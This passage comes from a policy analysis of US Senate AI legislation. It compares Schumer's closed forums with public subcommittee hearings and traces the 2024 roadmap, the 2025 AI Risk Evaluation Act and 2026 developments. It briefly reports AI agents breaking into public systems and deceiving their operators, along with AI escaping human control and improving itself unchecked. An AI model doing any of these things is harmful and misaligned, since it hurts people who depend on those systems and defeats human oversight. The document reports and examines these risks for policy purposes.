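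Schumer's second reason was better, at least on that day. Miller put attendance at more than 65, while the official transcript of the previous day's hearing lists seven senators, though Schumer had invited the whole Senate and Blumenthal was chairing one subcommittee. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, told reporters she had expected "a nothingburger" and had "learned a lot". Kennedy thought nobody could learn much from three-minute speeches. Most senators at the forum sat and listened, while the seven at the hearing took part. Listening might be enough for a senator preparing to vote on a bill, but one who had to write it would need to ask questions.

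Attendance fell after the first forum. At one of the November sessions most of the audience was staff, because senators had to vote on a spending package. A guest estimated for the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* that about ten senators joined the four hosts at some point during that session. Miller lists two senators besides the hosts at the eighth forum, on the risks of AI, which makes six at most, fewer than Blumenthal's seven. Her lists for the last five forums include neither Blumenthal nor Hawley, and the only Republican besides Rounds and Young is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. If the aim was to educate the Senate, the first forum did much more to achieve it than the later ones.

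On 13 September, Schumer suggested that he would share some later forums with the public, and he partly did. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, released by his office, made guests' written statements available. The roadmap's appendix links to statements from 20 of the 21 people at that forum and from many guests at later ones, but to none from the first. These statements contain only what guests chose to prepare and leave out the debate in the room, which was the reason for holding a forum. Schumer does not appear to have opened any of the sessions to the public. When Miller last updated her tracker, two days after the final forum, she still described the whole series as private.

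### Did open hearings reduce the industry's influence?

Hawley and Warren assumed that the industry would have less influence over senators in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the privacy subcommittee's six AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of recordings with 21 witnesses. She concluded that the industry had shaped those hearings too, and that its representatives dominated the witness list.

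How far the technology industry dominated the forum depends on who is counted. Leach writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants, but her table has 21 names. It labels eight as technology industry alone, including Altman, Smith, Dally, Montgomery and Amodei. Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell have a mixed label that includes the industry, and another two people had left it. The industry's share is 38 per cent on the narrowest count, 52 per cent with the mixed labels and 62 per cent with the former employees as well. Relying on the higher figures also means treating employment history as if it were an opinion. Marcus, for instance, had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

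Leach then read the testimony for recurring ideas, marking passages of one to six lines and writing memos on them. She found three that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values. Her best evidence is for the first. In May, Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

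Other examples are weaker. To show a senator sharing an industry idea, Leach quotes Dally and then Cory Booker saying the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker spoke in May, before Dally did in September. Similarly, she puts Dally's remark about preserving the American lead before a warning about China from Chris Coons of Delaware, who had also spoken in May. Both senators may have picked up these ideas from the industry elsewhere, but the quotations are not evidence of that. Leach gives representative examples but does not count how often each idea came up. She also writes that Blumenthal and Altman would not consider regulation that limited the companies' power, which seems inconsistent with their support for licences.

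Her study includes no closed meeting, so it cannot measure the effect of openness. The guest lists allow a rough comparison. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums (41 per cent) came from industry, close to the narrowest figure for the hearings. The first and last forums leaned further towards industry. At the first, 12 of the 22 guests were current or former technology executives. Technology and defence companies dominated the last, on national security, where Miller found two civil liberties groups and one union among the 21 guests.

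The forums also heard from groups that the hearings left out. None of the subcommittee's 21 witnesses represented a union or a civil rights organisation, while Miller counted 13 union representatives at the first seven forums. The subcommittee called only three or four witnesses at a time, but Blumenthal and Hawley could have included one such representative over six hearings. Their witnesses did get more time. The hearings lasted fifteen hours in total, or about 43 minutes per witness including senators' questions, while the fourth forum had two hours for 16 guests, or 7.5 minutes each.

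The Senate AI Working Group's lists for the nine forums contain 169 different people. Seven of them also testified to the subcommittee:

| Person | Subcommittee hearing | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | First, May 2023 | First |
| Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Second, July 2023 | Eighth, on AI risks |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Second, July 2023 | Eighth, on AI risks |
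| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Third, September 2023 | First |
| Danielle Coffey, News Media Alliance | Fourth, on journalism | Seventh, on transparency and copyright |
| Curtis LeGeyt, National Association of Broadcasters | Fourth, on journalism | Seventh, on transparency and copyright |
| Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face | Sixth, on insiders' perspectives | Fourth, on high-impact uses |

Three more companies sent one person to the hearings and others to the forums. Anthropic sent Amodei to the hearings and Clark and Jared Kaplan to the forums, IBM sent Montgomery to the hearings and Krishna to the forums, and NVIDIA sent Dally to the hearings and Huang to the forums. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, IBM and NVIDIA could therefore make their case to senators at both.

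Companies could also speak to senators outside both the hearings and the forums. Blumenthal told the Washington Examiner that he had met Smith privately before the September hearing, and that testimony from witnesses like him had helped inform the licensing framework. Smith then endorsed the framework at the public hearing. Open hearings don't prevent such private meetings, but they let outsiders check what companies tell senators on the record. Leach could do her study only because the subcommittee published its recordings.

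On the day of the first forum, Blumenthal said he hoped every executive there would testify under oath before him. Altman and Smith had already done so. None of the other 29 people on its official list, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai, testified at any of the subcommittee's six hearings.

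## The May 2024 roadmap and what became of licensing

Schumer's forums ended on 6 December 2023 with one session on the risks of AI, including catastrophic ones, and another on national security. Bengio and Russell, who in July had both asked the privacy subcommittee for licensing and a new agency, attended the session on risks. Schumer held the forums in private, so the closest thing to an official account of the guests' proposals is a passage in the roadmap, the policy report that he, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published on 15 May 2024.

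The Senate AI Working Group reported that guests had suggested several ways to decide which systems to regulate. Some were based on technical measures, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and others on how a system is used. Altman, Smith and Dally had differed over much the same choice in the public hearings. The four senators did not say who made each proposal or how many guests wanted licensing.

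### A report addressed to committees

The roadmap is 31 pages long, with 16 pages of policy and ten listing the forum guests. Its eight policy sections correspond to the eight forums after the first. The section on innovation comes first and is more than four pages long, while the one on safeguarding against risks is about a page and a half.

The senators' largest request was for federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". FedScoop noted that they took the figure from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of people from industry and academia. They suggested emergency appropriations to make up the difference until regular budgets reached that level.

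The senators' priorities for the emergency money included research across several agencies, unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, shared computing resources for researchers, and cybersecurity for local elections. They also included testing facilities at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute. Some of the money would therefore have gone to the science of testing, which Amodei had called immature in July 2023. The senators did not divide the $32 billion among these items or give a figure for the additional defence spending they wanted.

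On regulation, the roadmap mostly posed questions for committees, such as whether developers, deployers and users of AI needed new or clearer liability standards, and how to enforce any such standards. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed their own answer to the liability question eight months earlier.

The working group explained that AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, and that the group had always meant to complement the committees' work. That was reasonable, since the four senators could not report a bill themselves. But they set no deadlines and seldom said what any particular committee should do, other than Appropriations. They cited six bills by number, on research computing, prize competitions, small-business loans, statistics on automation and a review of financial rules.

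A few recommendations were firmer. The group supported a strong federal data privacy law and asked committees to develop legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also suggested considering a ban on social scoring, one of the practices Hartzog had wanted to outlaw.

### Testing, capabilities and the missing licence

In its main advice on testing, which was voluntary, the group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". It did not specify who would write those standards or check that a system met them. It also asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation of AI models".

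The group favored sorting systems by risk according to their capabilities. It asked committees to consider "a resilient risk regime that focuses on the capabilities of AI ...", protects companies' proprietary information, and leaves room for innovation. Where tests could not measure a capability directly, committees could look for a proxy. Altman had given Ossoff much the same answer in May 2023, with computing power as the proxy.

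A licence could fit into a regime of this kind, but the group neither mentioned licensing nor proposed a new regulator. It wrote that the roadmap was not an "exhaustive menu", so a committee could have proposed a licence without contradicting it.

The omission still seems deliberate. Guests at the first forum had disagreed about both licences and a new agency. The roadmap's introduction says the forums revealed both disagreement and consensus, but the recommendations cover only what the four senators considered areas of consensus. Licensing probably fell outside what the two Democrats and two Republicans could agree on, though they never gave that as their reason for leaving it out.

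| Subject | Licensing framework, September 2023 | Roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Compulsory for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk situations | Not mentioned |
| Regulator | A new independent oversight body | No new body; committees look for gaps in existing law and make sure existing regulators can get information |
| Liability | The oversight body and individuals can sue; Section 230 does not protect AI | Committees consider whether new or clearer standards are needed |
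| Export controls | Controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries | Committees develop a framework for deciding "when, or if" to control powerful systems, and study security features on chips |
| Transparency | Developers disclose training data, limitations, accuracy and safety; the public can search a database of models and incidents | Committees consider a coherent approach to public disclosure that does not inhibit innovation |
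| Children | Strict limits on generative AI involving children | Committees consider requiring companies to take reasonable steps to consider risks to children when designing products |

The two documents agree more on specific harms than on institutions. Both sets of senators wanted action on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and both wanted technical ways to identify AI-made content. Both also saw a use for audits, though the working group asked only for help developing commercial auditing standards.

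Congress has acted on at least one of these shared aims. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap probably contributed little to this, since the working group had only supported "consideration" of such legislation and Blumenthal and Hawley had already asked for a ban.

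### Reactions to the roadmap

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, praised the four senators for balancing AI's benefits and dangers while keeping the United States in the lead. It particularly liked the proposal to prepare government data for use with AI. The roadmap did not include a licensing regime, which IBM's chief executive had argued against at the first forum.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and thought the roadmap set the United States further apart from the European Union. Lawyers at Holland & Knight were more hopeful. *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap* (Stimers, Wooten and Serafino, 2024) told the firm's clients that the roadmap set the stage for AI legislation in the Senate.

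In June 2023, before the forums began, two advocacy groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the youth organisation Encode Justice, wrote to Schumer to support bipartisan legislation but oppose off-the-record meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), two of the center's leaders, called his decision to do much of the Senate's work on AI in private "a consequential mistake" that wasted a chance to lay a sound foundation for policy. They may be right, but public meetings would not necessarily have led to licensing. Krishna opposed licensing in public too, and the four senators would still have had to agree among themselves.

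### A compulsory test in place of a licence

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, just over two years after they announced their licensing framework. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

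Developers of these systems would have to join the programme and, on request, give the Secretary whatever the Secretary needed, which could include code, training data and model weights (the values that make a trained model work). The department would offer classified tests for dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and deception of the system's operators. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that did not cooperate could not release its system, even as open-source software, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

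Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described this as forcing developers to submit models for government testing before they reach the market. The bill's wording is weaker. It makes cooperation the condition for release, but does not require a model to pass or expressly require the tests to be finished. The Secretary might argue that a company that released a model halfway through testing was no longer participating. But if a cooperative company received a terrible report, nothing in the bill would stop it from releasing the model anyway, whereas a licensing authority could normally refuse permission.

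In other ways the bill is tougher than the 2023 framework, or at least more definite. Blumenthal and Hawley added a numerical threshold, a minimum fine and a rule for open-source models. The threshold would not cover Smith's small model that helps design a virus. A rule based on capabilities, which the working group had favoured, might cover it, but a company could much more easily tell whether it had passed 10²⁶ operations than whether its model had a particular capability.

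The two senators were also still pursuing licensing. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would have to recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and other rules based on the test results, and suggest any new office or agency needed to run them. In 2023 the senators had asked Congress to require licences, and CSET had objected that no one had yet defined the harms. Their new bill would require testing first and leave the design of a licence until afterwards. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

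The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no later action as of June 2026. The idea found another Republican supporter in Senator Blackburn, whose office published a draft of a broad AI bill in 2026. The part of her draft on the obligation to participate and the evaluation programme has nearly the same section headings as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

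### Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that AI agents breaking into public websites and systems had removed any remaining doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly warned about their companies' products.

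The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that it would not act first. President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for legislation before the November elections was "essentially shut".

A separate Senate draft went further than the evaluation bill in one respect. Negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. A government that can block a release has much of the power of a licensing authority. But the draft would also override state AI laws.

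Schumer, by then leader of the Democratic minority, was asking for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He had a better reason to close this briefing to the public than he had given for closing the forums, since officials cannot discuss classified material in public.

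On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives, and the White House announced that the executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The next day, Hawley held a public hearing in a Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his argument that an AI agent is a product and that its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

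Hawley was now pursuing lawsuits and testing through separate bills. The evaluation bill, which Blumenthal urged his colleagues at the hearing to support, does not give individuals a right to sue. Hawley's newer bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley said it would hold developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

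Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted strict liability for developers, so that victims would not have to prove recklessness or any other fault. He also warned that some criminal laws could be hard to apply because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations while companies are still developing models and using them internally. The evaluation bill's ban on release would not restrict internal use, but the Secretary could still demand information about the model.

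Most other Republicans on the subcommittee emphasised competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said it must keep innovating. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal had argued the same about a different set of commitments in July 2023.

### What the Democratic victory changes

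After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Schumer had to defend his leadership against Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who made AI central to his campaign. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) covers a news conference where Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He called for procedural changes so that powerful corporate interests could not stall bills indefinitely. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that his plan included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee.

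In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, who had attended Schumer's first forum, asked both candidates for a plan they could start on their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI, clear rules to hold companies accountable, and possibly a Senate select committee on AI, but he did not ask for licensing. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without human control.

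Schumer was elected Senate majority leader on 1 December, CBS News reported in *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. From January 2027 he will again decide which bills to bring to the floor, and Hawley will lose the chair of his subcommittee to a Democrat. According to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. That would make Whitehouse the committee's chair.

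The Commerce Committee, which has held the evaluation bill since 2025, may matter more to it than the Judiciary Committee. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on Commerce has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. She would normally become chair, and might prefer to start from that framework.

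Democrats will also find it easier to get reluctant executives to testify. Under current rules, the chair of the full Homeland Security Committee can issue a subpoena after notifying the ranking member, while the chairs of Judiciary and Commerce generally need the ranking member's agreement or a vote. A Democratic chair of Homeland Security could subpoena Altman if he declined another invitation, unless the committee changes its rules in January.

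Passing a law will be harder. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans, possibly including Hawley, would have to join them. McQue (2026) reported for NPR that Democrats would also face stiff opposition from the Trump administration. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house.
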